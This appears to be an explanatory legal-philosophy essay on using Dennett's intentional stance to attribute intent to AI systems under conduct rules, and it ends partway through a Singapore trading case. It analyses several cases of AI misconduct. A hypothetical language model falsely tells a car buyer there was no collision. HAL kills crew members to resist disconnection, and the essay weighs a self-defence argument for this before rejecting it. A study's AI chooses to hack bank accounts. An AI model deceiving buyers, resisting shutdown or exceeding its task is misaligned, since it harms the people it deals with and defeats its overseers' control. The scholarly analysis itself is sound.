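# The Intentional Stance as Grounds for Attributing Intent in AI Conduct Rules

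## What the intentional stance is and what law means by intent

The intentional stance is a method of predicting behavior by treating a person, an animal or a machine as a rational agent. Someone who adopts it works out what that agent would believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method and wrote about it throughout his career, from *Intentional Systems* (1971) to a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). He also came to defend the stronger claim that anything the method predicts well enough really does have beliefs and desires.

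The claim matters for regulation because many rules depend on a state of mind. A statute may prohibit "intentionally" damaging a computer, and a company's safety policy may prohibit its models from acting "deceptively". Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can write messages and operate other software. Suppose a man asks one to sell his used car and gives it a file that includes a repair bill for a collision. When a buyer asks about accidents, the model replies that there have been none. The file and the message are all a regulator needs if the rule covers every false statement that misleads a buyer. But if it covers only intentional deception, she must also identify someone or something that intended to deceive.

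Dennett's criterion might help her judge whether crediting the model with a desire to sell and a belief about the collision predicts what it does. Two further questions are whether the model truly has that desire and belief, and whether a legal consequence should follow. Dennett's main argument concerns the step from predicting a system's behavior this way to concluding that it truly has beliefs and desires. He took up legal guilt separately, in an essay on whether a computer could have a guilty mind.

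### The three stances

In 1971 Dennett explained the intentional stance by describing three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, so people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program and assume that every part works as designed. The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the opponent would work out the best move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, and the prediction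 can fail if either assumption is wrong. The choice among stances is practical. The same person can use the intentional stance to play the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the steps. The observer first decides to treat the system as rational, then works out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will pursue those desires in the light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward. The observer attributes to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Attributing a false belief requires a special history, such as a lie or an illusion. For people, the observer starts with desires for survival, food, comfort and the like,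 and adds desires for whatever the person believes is a means to them. Speech makes far more specific desires possible, since nobody would attribute a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette to a creature that could not ask for one.

Under this rule, an observer of the car sale would attribute to the model a belief that the car has been in a collision, because the bill is in the file, and a desire to sell, because of its instructions. Whether she should expect it to lie depends on what else she thinks it wants. If she had also attributed a strong desire to be honest, she would have predicted disclosure, and the denial would force her to revise something. Dennett observed that people in this position first adjust the information ("he must not have heard") or the weight of the goals, and only later doubt that the other party is rational at all. Here, she might first suppose that the model never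 processed the bill.

The design stance gives another description of the model's behavior. Advertisements for used cars very often state that the car has had no accidents, and a model trained on such text might reproduce the phrase whatever the file contains. Both descriptions fit the message that the buyer received, but they lead to different predictions in other cases, for instance if the seller orders full disclosure, or if disclosure would help the sale because the buyer wants a damaged car for parts. Such cases show how much attributing intent helps an observer predict what the model will do.

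Some writers think that language models already require the intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that neither the physical nor the design stance suffices, because the models' output is in practice indistinguishable from a human agent's, and because thinking of a model as a trained network hardly helps anyone trying to get useful work out of it. The point about usefulness is stronger, since text can read exactly like a person's even when the beliefs and desires one would assign to a person are a poor guide to what comes next.

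The word "intentional" can mislead lawyers. Dennett took it from the philosopher Franz Brentano, who used it to mean that a thought is about something. In 1971 Dennett capitalized the word to distinguish this sense from acting intentionally. Beliefs, hopes and fears are all intentional in Brentano's sense. A mouse that avoids the hole where it sees a cat is an intentional system, but this does not show that it can have criminal intent. Attributing intent in the legal sense requires the further claim that the system did a particular act because it wanted some result and believed the act would bring it about.

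### The thermostat, and why prediction has to be extensive

Correctly predicting a thing's behaviour by assigning it beliefs is not enough to show that it has them, or everything would have beliefs. Dennett's example was the lectern he was speaking from. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it will stay put, and it does. This prediction never fails, but it is worthless, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

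A thermostat is a harder case. We can usefully describe it to someone who knows nothing of its wiring by saying that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer and so turns on the boiler. Dennett was willing to grant it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, but he asked what they were about. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Dennett then imagined adding an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear, enough geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and there are better grounds for saying that its internal states concern the warmth of this room. He found no point at which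 a mere mechanism becomes a believer, and the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very large one.

This is why his definition of an intentional system requires behaviour that is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the stance. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a more specific requirement, which he called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. The goal of getting food unites these behaviours, whereas a physiological account would not reveal anything that only they share. A thermostat's behaviour lacks this variety, so there is nothing for a goal to unify. By the same standard, a single false sentence about a car is weak evidence of intent. If the model also left out the photograph of the repaired door, discouraged an independent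 inspection and changed the subject when the buyer mentioned insurance records, the aim of hiding the collision would unify acts that otherwise have little in common.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, read Dennett as answering the objection that even thermometers would have beliefs by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. That requirement is sensible for a regulator, but the best explanation for a layman may add nothing for an engineer, and Dennett thought it intolerable that the same machine should be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

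### Real patterns or a handy fiction

The philosopher Robert Nozick offered an extreme version of this difficulty. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the motion of particles, and so don't need the intentional stance. The case raises the question of whether human beings would have no beliefs from the Martian point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would overlook a real regularity in the world if they did not also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

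In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made "real" more exact by borrowing a measure from the mathematics of randomness. A picture made of 900 black and white dots can always be sent dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, repeat, with the following exceptions." The data contain a real pattern if some description is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description. Exceptions ("noise") are allowed, but each one lengthens the message, and with enough of them it is no shorter than the full list.

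On Dennett's account, beliefs and desires count as real in the same way. His example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under one simple rule. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move and assuming the computer will play it. The second method may give the wrong answer, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less calculation.

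One could read all this as the defence of a convenient fiction, and the 1971 paper lends itself to that reading. In it, Dennett wrote of treating the computer "as if" it had beliefs, and added that his definition does not imply that intentional systems really have them. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. That is useful for protecting a water pump, but it is not evidence that lightning has desires. If the intent of a language model is like that, a regulator who finds that the model meant to deceive has used a figure of speech, and any duty or penalty that follows will need some other justification. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin object to machine intent on similar grounds, calling it a metaphor.

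Dennett's later view is harder to dismiss. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open, though claims about them can still be right or wrong. He called his position "mild realism" and placed it between the views of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who held that the pattern lay only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett declined to say whether his view was ultimately realism or instrumentalism (the doctrine that a theory is only a tool for prediction), and thought the view was clearer than either label.

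Mild realism creates a serious problem for law, because the intentional stance gives its firmest results about long runs of behaviour, while a court usually has to decide about a single act. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most of what she believes and wants, and both predict her well over the years, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she will not. If she does, Brown was not necessarily right about her mind, because Jones can count the event as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett accepted that there may be no deeper fact to decide between them. He still thought that some interpretations could be ruled out, such as the claim that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for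 chocolates wrapped in foil.

### Interpretationism

Philosophers call the general position interpretationism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), hold that a machine or a person has a given set of beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its behavior "sufficiently well" by assuming that it has them and is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, extend the position to intentions, without requiring consciousness or any particular inner state.

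The "if" makes the position attractive for conduct rules because it turns a question about machine minds into one that evidence of behaviour can answer. But "sufficiently well" sets no threshold, so a rule would have to supply one. The position is also disputed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that most philosophers of mind favour some form of representationalism, on which a belief depends on how a system stores and uses information internally. They also discuss accounts on which having a belief partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. Someone who holds either view can accept that attributing beliefs to a model successfully predicts its behaviour and still deny that the model believes anything. Smolin and Wilder leave this dispute open and test only whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour.

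### What law means by intent

Criminal lawyers use the term *mens rea*, "guilty mind", for the mental element of an offence. The best-known classification is in the Model Penal Code, which has four levels of culpability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The table gives the test for each level where the offence concerns a result, with a human car seller as the example.

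| Level | Test under the Code | The car seller |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | He denies the collision in order to mislead the buyer |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He cares only about saving time, but knows that his standard advertisement will mislead her |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | He suspects a collision, does not check, and says there was none |
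| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it is a gross departure from reasonable care | He never thinks of opening the file |

In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. Elsewhere the word often has a wider meaning. American tort law, for example, generally treats a result as intended if the actor knew it was substantially certain to follow. The meaning of "deceptively" varies even more. Smolin and Wilder take deception to require knowingly misleading someone, and a claim of fraud usually requires knowledge or recklessness. But the US Federal Trade Commission can find an advertisement deceptive without showing that the advertiser meant to mislead. A regulator should therefore settle which mental state the rule requires, if any, before asking whether a model had it.

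Purpose and knowledge correspond fairly well to what the intentional stance assigns, which is a desire for a result and a belief that an act will produce it. Recklessness combines a belief about a risk with a judgement that taking it was unjustified, and successfully predicting behaviour does not establish that judgement. Negligence requires no belief about the risk. The Code's definition of purpose is a further obstacle because it requires a "conscious" object, whereas interpretationism does not require consciousness. If "conscious" means only that the person was not acting by accident or oversight, the gap may be small. If it implies experience, a model could fully satisfy Goldstein and Lederman's condition without having a purpose in the Code's sense. Even a finding of purpose would not establish that anyone deserves blame, since a person who injures an attacker in self-defence acts with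 intent but commits no crime.

Courts cannot observe a mental state in people either. Without a credible confession, judges and juries infer it from what the defendant did and said, what he had seen, how he prepared and what he tried to hide. Under an old maxim, people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes this, because they might treat the presumption as binding or expect the defendant to disprove it. Jurors may still draw the inference if the evidence persuades them. England's Criminal Justice Act 1967 likewise directs courts to decide intent on all the evidence.

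This reasoning is close to Dennett's. To illustrate his rule for assigning beliefs, Dennett wrote that a man who was present, sighted and awake while someone loaded a gun will meet with "utter skepticism" if he says he did not know it was loaded. The likeness is good evidence that lawyers already use the intentional stance to find intent. But it does not show that they accept interpretationism, the view that having a state of mind is nothing more than fitting the best predictive pattern. Courts treat conduct as fallible evidence of a state of mind that the defendant either had or lacked. The difference seldom matters in a human trial, because nobody disputes that the defendant has a mind and the jury only has to decide what was in it. With a language model, the assumption that lets jurors infer knowledge from exposure is in dispute.

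### Whose intent counts

A rule that requires intent may concern the intent of the developer who trained the model, the user who set it to work, or the model itself, and any of these could apply to the car sale. If the owner told the model to conceal the collision, he had the purpose and used the model to carry it out, as he might have used a forged letter. If the developer rewarded the model in training for completed sales, and knew from its own tests that the model had begun to lie to buyers, the developer arguably acted recklessly, or even knowingly. Both findings concern human beings, or a company that acts through them, and a court can reach them by ordinary inference without taking a view on machine minds.

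The hard case is one where the owner asked for an honest sale, the developer trained and tested for honesty, and the model denied the collision anyway. An intent-based rule covers that denial only if the model's own intent counts, or if the law attributes that intent to a principal, the person or company the model acted for. Otherwise the buyer must rely on a rule about negligence or outcomes. The term "the model" is also ambiguous. Smolin and Wilder list several things that might hold beliefs, including the trained network that serves every user, one instance of it working from a particular text, and a persona it adopts. The instance that sold the car had read the repair bill, but another instance answering someone else at that moment had not.

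## Dennett on whether Deep Blue or HAL could have a guilty mind

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) considered whether a machine's own state of mind could make it guilty of a crime. He drafted the essay for *HAL's Legacy*, a 1997 collection about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and MIT Press republished it online in 2020. In the film, HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and talks and plays chess with the crew. After it wrongly reports a fault, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills one of them, Frank Poole, and three hibernating crew members before the other, Dave Bowman, disconnects it.

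Dennett's essay begins with a 1981 accident at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, where a malfunctioning robotic arm crushed to death a repairman who had not shut it down properly. Since machines kill workers every day, Dennett asked why a Philadelphia newspaper had reported this case. He answered that people imagine a robot might have evil intentions, and so might be capable of murder.

### Purposes and beliefs on the chessboard

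Dennett took his account of *mens rea*, or guilty mind, from a dictionary of philosophy, which lists states of purpose, states of belief and the "nonmental state of negligence". None of these requires feelings. A murderer who kills coldly is no less guilty, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind. Dennett added that many computer programs already had purposes and beliefs.

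Dennett's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took the time to capture a distant pawn because it had calculated that it could do so safely. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, would never have dared to consider the move. Dennett concluded that Deep Blue, not its designers, had beaten Kasparov, and that the designers deserved congratulations as Kasparov's teachers did when Kasparov won.

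This argument counters the common objection that any purpose in a machine's behaviour belongs to its programmers. IBM's engineers wanted Deep Blue to win, but none of them aimed to take that pawn at that moment. The same could be true of a language model that lies about a used car when its owner and developer both wanted an honest sale.

Dennett then asked whether these "skeletal versions of human beliefs and desires" were enough for legal culpability, and answered "Not quite". He found it hard to say what was missing when he considered only chess, because a chess computer has no opportunity to do wrong and cannot consider cheating.

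### What Deep Blue lacked

Dennett imagined a grandmaster who could save a life by secretly losing a game. We might blame the grandmaster for winning, but we could not blame Deep Blue, which knows nothing about lives or promises. To be open to blame, it would need far more information about the world and a way to manage many competing projects. It would also have to watch its own thinking for bad habits, oversights and dead ends. That would make it what he called a higher-order intentional system, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He held that nothing can be morally responsible without this capacity, a claim he had already made in his 1976 paper *Conditions of Personhood*.

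A car seller who wants his commission has a first-order desire. If he also wishes that he cared less about money, he has a desire about a desire, and he can try to change. Dennett seems to require higher-order desires because they make an agent self-critical and therefore teachable. Deep Blue kept track of the lines it had already searched, but it could not revise that policy, which its designers had fixed, or discuss the themes of its own play. Dennett was not entirely sure of these facts because he had found no good source on how Deep Blue worked, and in the draft he asked the book's editor, David Stork, to correct him.

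HAL seems to meet this condition. It notices that a fault is new to it, remarking that it has never seen anything quite like it, and complains that it cannot put its suspicions about the mission out of its mind. It tells Dave that it still has great enthusiasm for the mission. Dennett thought this could be sincere or a desperate ploy, and that any being able to mean such a statement must also be able to make it insincerely.

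Language models easily pass the conversational part of this test. They can discuss their earlier answers and list the errors they are prone to. But they have learned from a great deal of text in which people do the same, and Dennett allowed that HAL's "I'm afraid" might be a canned phrase. By his standard of prediction, the better evidence is whether we can predict what a model does from its descriptions of itself. For example, if a model reports that it tends to exaggerate the condition of cars, we can look at whether it then checks its advertisements for exaggeration.

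Dennett's other condition was knowledge of human life, including a little understanding or empathy. This was a modest requirement, since we hold people responsible even when they are hopeless at imagining themselves in someone else's position. He estimated that writing this knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries and thought the only practical way to acquire it was years of learning with a body. He bet on Cog, a humanoid robot then being built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Language models have since picked up much of this knowledge from text, without learning through a body. This counts against his view of how a machine would acquire the knowledge, but not against the condition itself, because he regarded the body as only a practical requirement.

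### The case for HAL's defence

A system that met both conditions might still have an excuse, and Dennett considered several that we accept from people. For example, HAL might have been insane. If it had internal states that redirected its attention and reordered its priorities as emotions do, those states could have broken down, either suddenly through a blown fuse or gradually under the stress of the mission. Dennett thought proof of such a breakdown should justify a verdict of diminished responsibility.

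HAL might also have been a victim of brainwashing, since Arthur C. Clarke's novel describes it as "trained for his mission". Dennett proposed that training starts to diminish responsibility when it leaves an agent unable to respond to reasons and new evidence. The only sign of this in HAL was that it had made a mistake, although its makers called it incapable of error. Dennett found this weak evidence, because HAL relied on heuristics, shortcuts that save a program from examining every possibility, and any program that uses them can make mistakes.

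Dennett gave most attention to duress, in which he included self-defence. This excuse assumes that the agent was rational and had an overwhelming reason to act. Speaking as HAL's counsel, he argued that disconnecting HAL was assault, not murder, because Dave removed its memory units without destroying them. HAL may not have understood that the process was reversible. In that case, its ignorance might be excusable, its trainers might be at fault for not explaining this, and its fear might justify self-defence. If HAL believed that its disconnection would endanger the mission, it faced the same dilemma as a person who valued the mission above everything. The essay ends with this dilemma and does not give a verdict.

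HAL's defence is weaker than Dennett made it sound. The three hibernating crew members threatened nobody, so self-defence could not justify killing them. HAL could only argue that the mission made their deaths necessary, and English courts have generally refused since 1884 to accept necessity as a defence to murder.

### Conditions of intent and conditions of blame

Dennett called Deep Blue an intentional system without reservation, but he denied that its beliefs and desires were enough to make it culpable. His position therefore doesn't support the view that a model is guilty merely because attributing a bad purpose to it predicts what it does.

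However, a rule that does not punish machines may not require guilt. For example, it might require a developer to withdraw any model that intentionally deceives customers. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who propose treating AI conduct as intentional, also want attribution without blame. For such a rule, the extra conditions for guilt matter only if they bear on intent itself.

Most of the excuses, including self-defence, do not negate intent. A brainwashed assassin still means to kill. Insanity sometimes negates intent. Under the traditional English test, a defendant may not have known what he was doing, which undermines intent, or may not have known that it was wrong, which does not. Ignorance can also negate intent, since a seller who has never heard of a collision is not trying to hide it. But HAL's supposed ignorance was about what disconnection would do to HAL, and it knew well enough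 what it was doing to Frank. For a regulator concerned with safety, HAL's best defence makes matters worse. A computer that kills because of a blown fuse needs a repair, but one that kills because it has concluded that disconnection threatens its mission can be expected to kill again whenever it reaches that conclusion.

Higher-order intentionality is mainly a condition of blame too, since Deep Blue could aim at a pawn without reflecting on its aims. Deception is a partial exception. To deceive a buyer, a seller must want her to believe something false, which is a desire about someone else's belief. A regulator would have to show that a model's behaviour depends on what the buyer believes, but not that the model reflects on its own motives. She could test this by checking what the model tells a buyer who has already read the repair bill. If it still says that the car has had no accidents,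 it may only be repeating a stock phrase.

A system's knowledge of the world limits what it can intend. Deep Blue could not have intended to humiliate Kasparov, because it had no information about his pride. To be blameworthy for humiliating someone, a system would also have to understand why humiliation is wrong.

### Whether lay people attribute guilty minds to machines

Jurors often decide whether a defendant had a guilty mind, so it matters how people without legal or technical training judge machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) report an early experiment on this with 513 participants in the United States. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "equipped with artificial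 intelligence, which can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In one ending a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in the other heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants then rated Jarvis on scales from 1 to 7.

The ratings depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. With variation due to other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for about 4 per cent. Participants judged the act about equally wrong for all three agents and attributed similar levels of knowledge to them. Average agreement that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water was below the midpoint in every version. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, participants attributed something like knowledge or recklessness to the robot, but not purpose.

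Unlike the others, the robot received less blame from participants when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once harm has occurred, people look for a human who can answer for it.

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether participants were speaking figuratively. On a second screen, participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If participants had meant a robot's knowledge metaphorically, they should have preferred the cautious wordings for the robot. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people mean such attributions literally. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because participants could agree with all four statements. Ratings of the first two were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that many people ignored the quotation marks.

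A more serious limitation is that the story included the words "Jarvis knows this". Participants accepted a mental state that the experimenters had given the robot, whereas a juror would have to infer one from conduct. O'Reilly (2025), in *Robots as Moral Agents*, concluded from a series of experiments that describing a robot in mental terms can influence how much intention and responsibility people attribute to it.

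Later studies have confirmed that people will blame machines, but they did not repeat the test of guilty mental states. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Overall, participants rated an AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average, though the average in Japan did not differ significantly from it. They rated a human pilot clearly higher.

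Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that blame depends heavily on who chose the means. In their story, an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average blame rating was 47 out of 100 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI received 74 and the user 50. A human who made the same choice on an AI's instruction received 94. Participants also thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm when it chose to hack than when it was ordered to, although it did the same hacking in both cases.

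People are less ready to blame an AI when they have to divide fault among several parties. In an experiment with 199 mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that only 36 per cent assigned any fault to the AI system. Those who did were hardly more inclined than the others to attribute planning or feeling to the AI systems they used every day. The cases involved accidental harm, so the results show little about intent, but they suggest that people can fault a machine without thinking it has much of a mind.

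### Whether the habit justifies the attribution

None of these experiments tested whether attributing mental states to a machine helps predict what it does. Participants did not have to forecast Jarvis's behaviour, and because Jarvis is fictional, there was no behaviour to check a forecast against. The results show that people readily take the intentional stance, but Dennett's criterion depends on how well the stance predicts behaviour. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people correctly see that a robot pursues goals but wrongly infer that it has mental states. An interpretationist would reply that the inference is sound if the robot's behaviour is rich enough. The survey cannot settle that dispute, because both sides expect people to make the inference.

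Dennett came to see the habit of treating fluent machines as people as dangerous. Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) quotes his essay in *The Atlantic*, where he called the urge to do so "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". If so, the urge is poor evidence about any particular machine, since people will feel it whether or not the machine has stable aims. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he wanted the makers of such systems to be liable for their misuse. A commenter there objected that Dennett had little principled basis for his position, because people may find it useful to treat the machines as real. But he had held since the 1970s that being a person takes more than being an intentional system, so he could accept that treating the machines this way is useful and still deny that they are people.

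The better argument for relying on the habit comes from law. Courts often give statutory words their ordinary meaning, so if ordinary speakers say without irony that a robot knew of a risk, perhaps "knowingly" in a statute covers robots. This is a reasonable argument about the word's meaning, but it does not show that a given robot knew anything. Ordinary usage is also inconsistent. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had acted "knowingly" when their instructions also mentioned "recklessly". A legislature would do better to specify whether the word covers machines.

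Excluding machines from blame can shift fault to users and victims. Nguyen and colleagues told their mock jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. Some of that shift reflected a proportional increase in everyone's share, but in about a quarter of the verdicts the user's or victim's share rose by more than that. Since a victim's own fault can reduce or bar compensation, a rule that excludes machine fault should also specify who bears the machine's share.

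## Sartor on software agents, and a trading dispute in Singapore

States of mind matter in commercial disputes too, although Dennett's conditions for guilt matter little there because nobody is trying to punish a machine. A court may set aside a contract because one party was mistaken or deceived, and it may have to decide what the other party knew. Giovanni Sartor (2009) argued in *Cognitive automata and the law* that when software makes a contract by itself, the court should sometimes ask what the software knew.

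Sartor, a legal theorist, thought lawmakers who reject this idea have two unattractive options. They could remove belief and intention from the law, which would offend most people's sense of justice. Or they could keep those concepts for people and judge machines under separate rules that refer only to outward behaviour, but then similar disputes would end differently. He preferred to read the existing concepts broadly enough to cover some machines.

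### Delegation

Sartor extended Dennett's point about chess computers to software agents, programs that carry out a task without supervision, such as finding and buying goods online. People who trade with such an agent cannot even see its code, so Sartor concluded that they can usually predict its behavior only by taking the intentional stance.

Sartor did not settle whether beliefs attributed in this way are real. He imagined two programs that always make the same moves at draughts, one by evaluating positions and the other by looking up each position in a large table. If beliefs are only a way of interpreting behaviour, we must credit both programs with them or neither, but if they are internal states, we might credit only one. Sartor thought lawyers could use both views, because a trading partner sees only the program's behaviour, while someone with access to the program can inspect its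 internal workings.

The weakness of this account is that it requires so little. An internal state counts as a belief if it varies with some outside situation and helps the system respond appropriately. A website that stores the name a customer types therefore "believes" that this is the customer's name. A thermostat would also qualify, though it lacks the variety of behaviour that Dennett and Bennett required, and Sartor was even willing to say that a plant knows a parasite is attacking it. This would be far too loose a basis for punishment, but Sartor could accept it because the legal consequences fall on the user and he had a separate reason for imposing them.

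That reason is delegation. A shopkeeper who uses a computer to work out a price adopts the result as his own, so a court need only ask about his mistake. But when an agent buys and sells without review, no person has any belief about the particular contract. The user has only a general intention that the agent will gather information, make choices and commit him to them. Sartor held that the contract binds the user because he chose to delegate, and that the agent's beliefs and intentions should then count much as the user's own would have. Statutes that make electronic contracts binding do not settle what happens if the agent makes a mistake.

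### A gold ring and a harmless message

Suppose a software agent sells old jewellery from a database in which an expert has listed a gold ring as gold-coated silver. The agent offers the ring for 20 euros and a buyer accepts, although the photograph clearly shows the words "solid gold 18 K". Many legal systems would release a human seller from this sale, because the buyer could recognise the mistake. Sartor thought the agent's user should also be able to cancel, because the agent believed the ring was silver and the buyer could recognise that this was wrong. If software cannot believe anything, it cannot be mistaken and the sale stands, which Sartor found absurd.

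He treated fraud in the same way. Someone who gives a website a false name has deceived it, so courts could apply the ordinary rules on deception, at least by analogy. Lawyers in most countries had been reluctant to do this, so legislatures had to pass special laws on computer fraud. The approach also protects people who deal with an agent. They may assume that it believes what it tells them, and if it chooses to give them false information, its owner may have to pay. In the used-car case, the buyer could treat the model's denial as a lie and claim against the owner, even though the owner had asked for an honest sale.

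The ring example does not quite prove that courts need to find beliefs in software. The expert who prepared the database was also mistaken, and a court could rely on that mistake instead. It could also refuse to let a buyer profit from an error he could see.

Sartor's example from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, is harder to explain without referring to the agent's intent. An agent sends another computer the message "price offered Euro 75", which triggers a hidden fault and crashes the system. The agent may be making an honest offer, or it may know about the fault and send the message to cause the crash. Such a message does not normally crash anything, so a court that considered only normal effects would excuse the user in both cases, and people would have an incentive to build agents that exploit the faults of other systems. Sartor would hold the user liable for damage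 that the agent intended, foresaw, or should have foreseen and avoided. He compared this with an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs, which does not require the employer to have foreseen them.

Sartor assumed that the court would have enough evidence to tell the two agents apart. The message is the same in both versions, so any evidence would have to come from the agent's other behaviour. An agent that wants the crash should look for the fault beforehand and lose interest once the owner has repaired it. An agent that wants to buy should make similar offers to systems that work properly, and follow up the replies.

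None of this gives the agent rights or duties. An agent that contracts for its user must be able to create rights and duties for the user, but it doesn't need any of its own. Sartor also saw practical objections to making agents legal persons. A creditor would not know where to sue a program that has no address. Programs can vanish, split into parts or multiply into identical copies, and a user could empty an agent's account and leave its debts unpaid. Anyone who wants to limit their liability can instead set up a company and have it use the agent. *The Phantom Agent* similarly relies on existing doctrines, including corporate attribution, to assign AI conduct to human principals.

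### What a program knows

In 2011 the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White published a book on the same problem, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They begin their first chapter with the intentional stance and then consider artificial agents as legal agents of the people who operate them, whereas Sartor had drawn only an analogy with human sales agents. They also offer a definition of knowledge. As Chopra set it out in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information* (2012), an artificial agent knows something if it is true and the agent has ready access to the information, can use it to do its job, and acquired it through a reliable process.

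For example, Amazon's website knows a customer's address if the address is correct, the site can retrieve it without an impractically long computation, it can send books there, and the code that recorded it worked properly. The definition reflects the fact that we often count information as known when it is easy to retrieve. A passer-by asked whether he knows the time will say yes while still reaching for his phone.

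Chopra and White, like Dennett, make a mental state depend on what a system can do, but their definition of knowledge requires only that the agent *can* use the information. If the repair bill is in the language model's file and the model could have used it, the model arguably knows about the collision even if it never processed the page. An observer taking the intentional stance would not attribute that belief to the model if it made no difference to the model's behaviour. The broader definition has the practical advantage that a company could not escape knowledge of its own records by leaving them to software. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), Chopra and White had already asked when an agent's knowledge counts as its principal's. However, their definition is close to what lawyers call constructive knowledge, meaning what someone should have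 known, and it does not help a regulator decide whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

Chopra and White went further than Sartor on legal personhood, arguing that granting it to artificial agents would be coherent and might happen in the future. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, noted that most respondents in an online symposium had focused on this speculative claim and neglected the book's more modest proposals on contracts and knowledge, which do not depend on personhood.

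### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when computers trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling each ether to keep the program running. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

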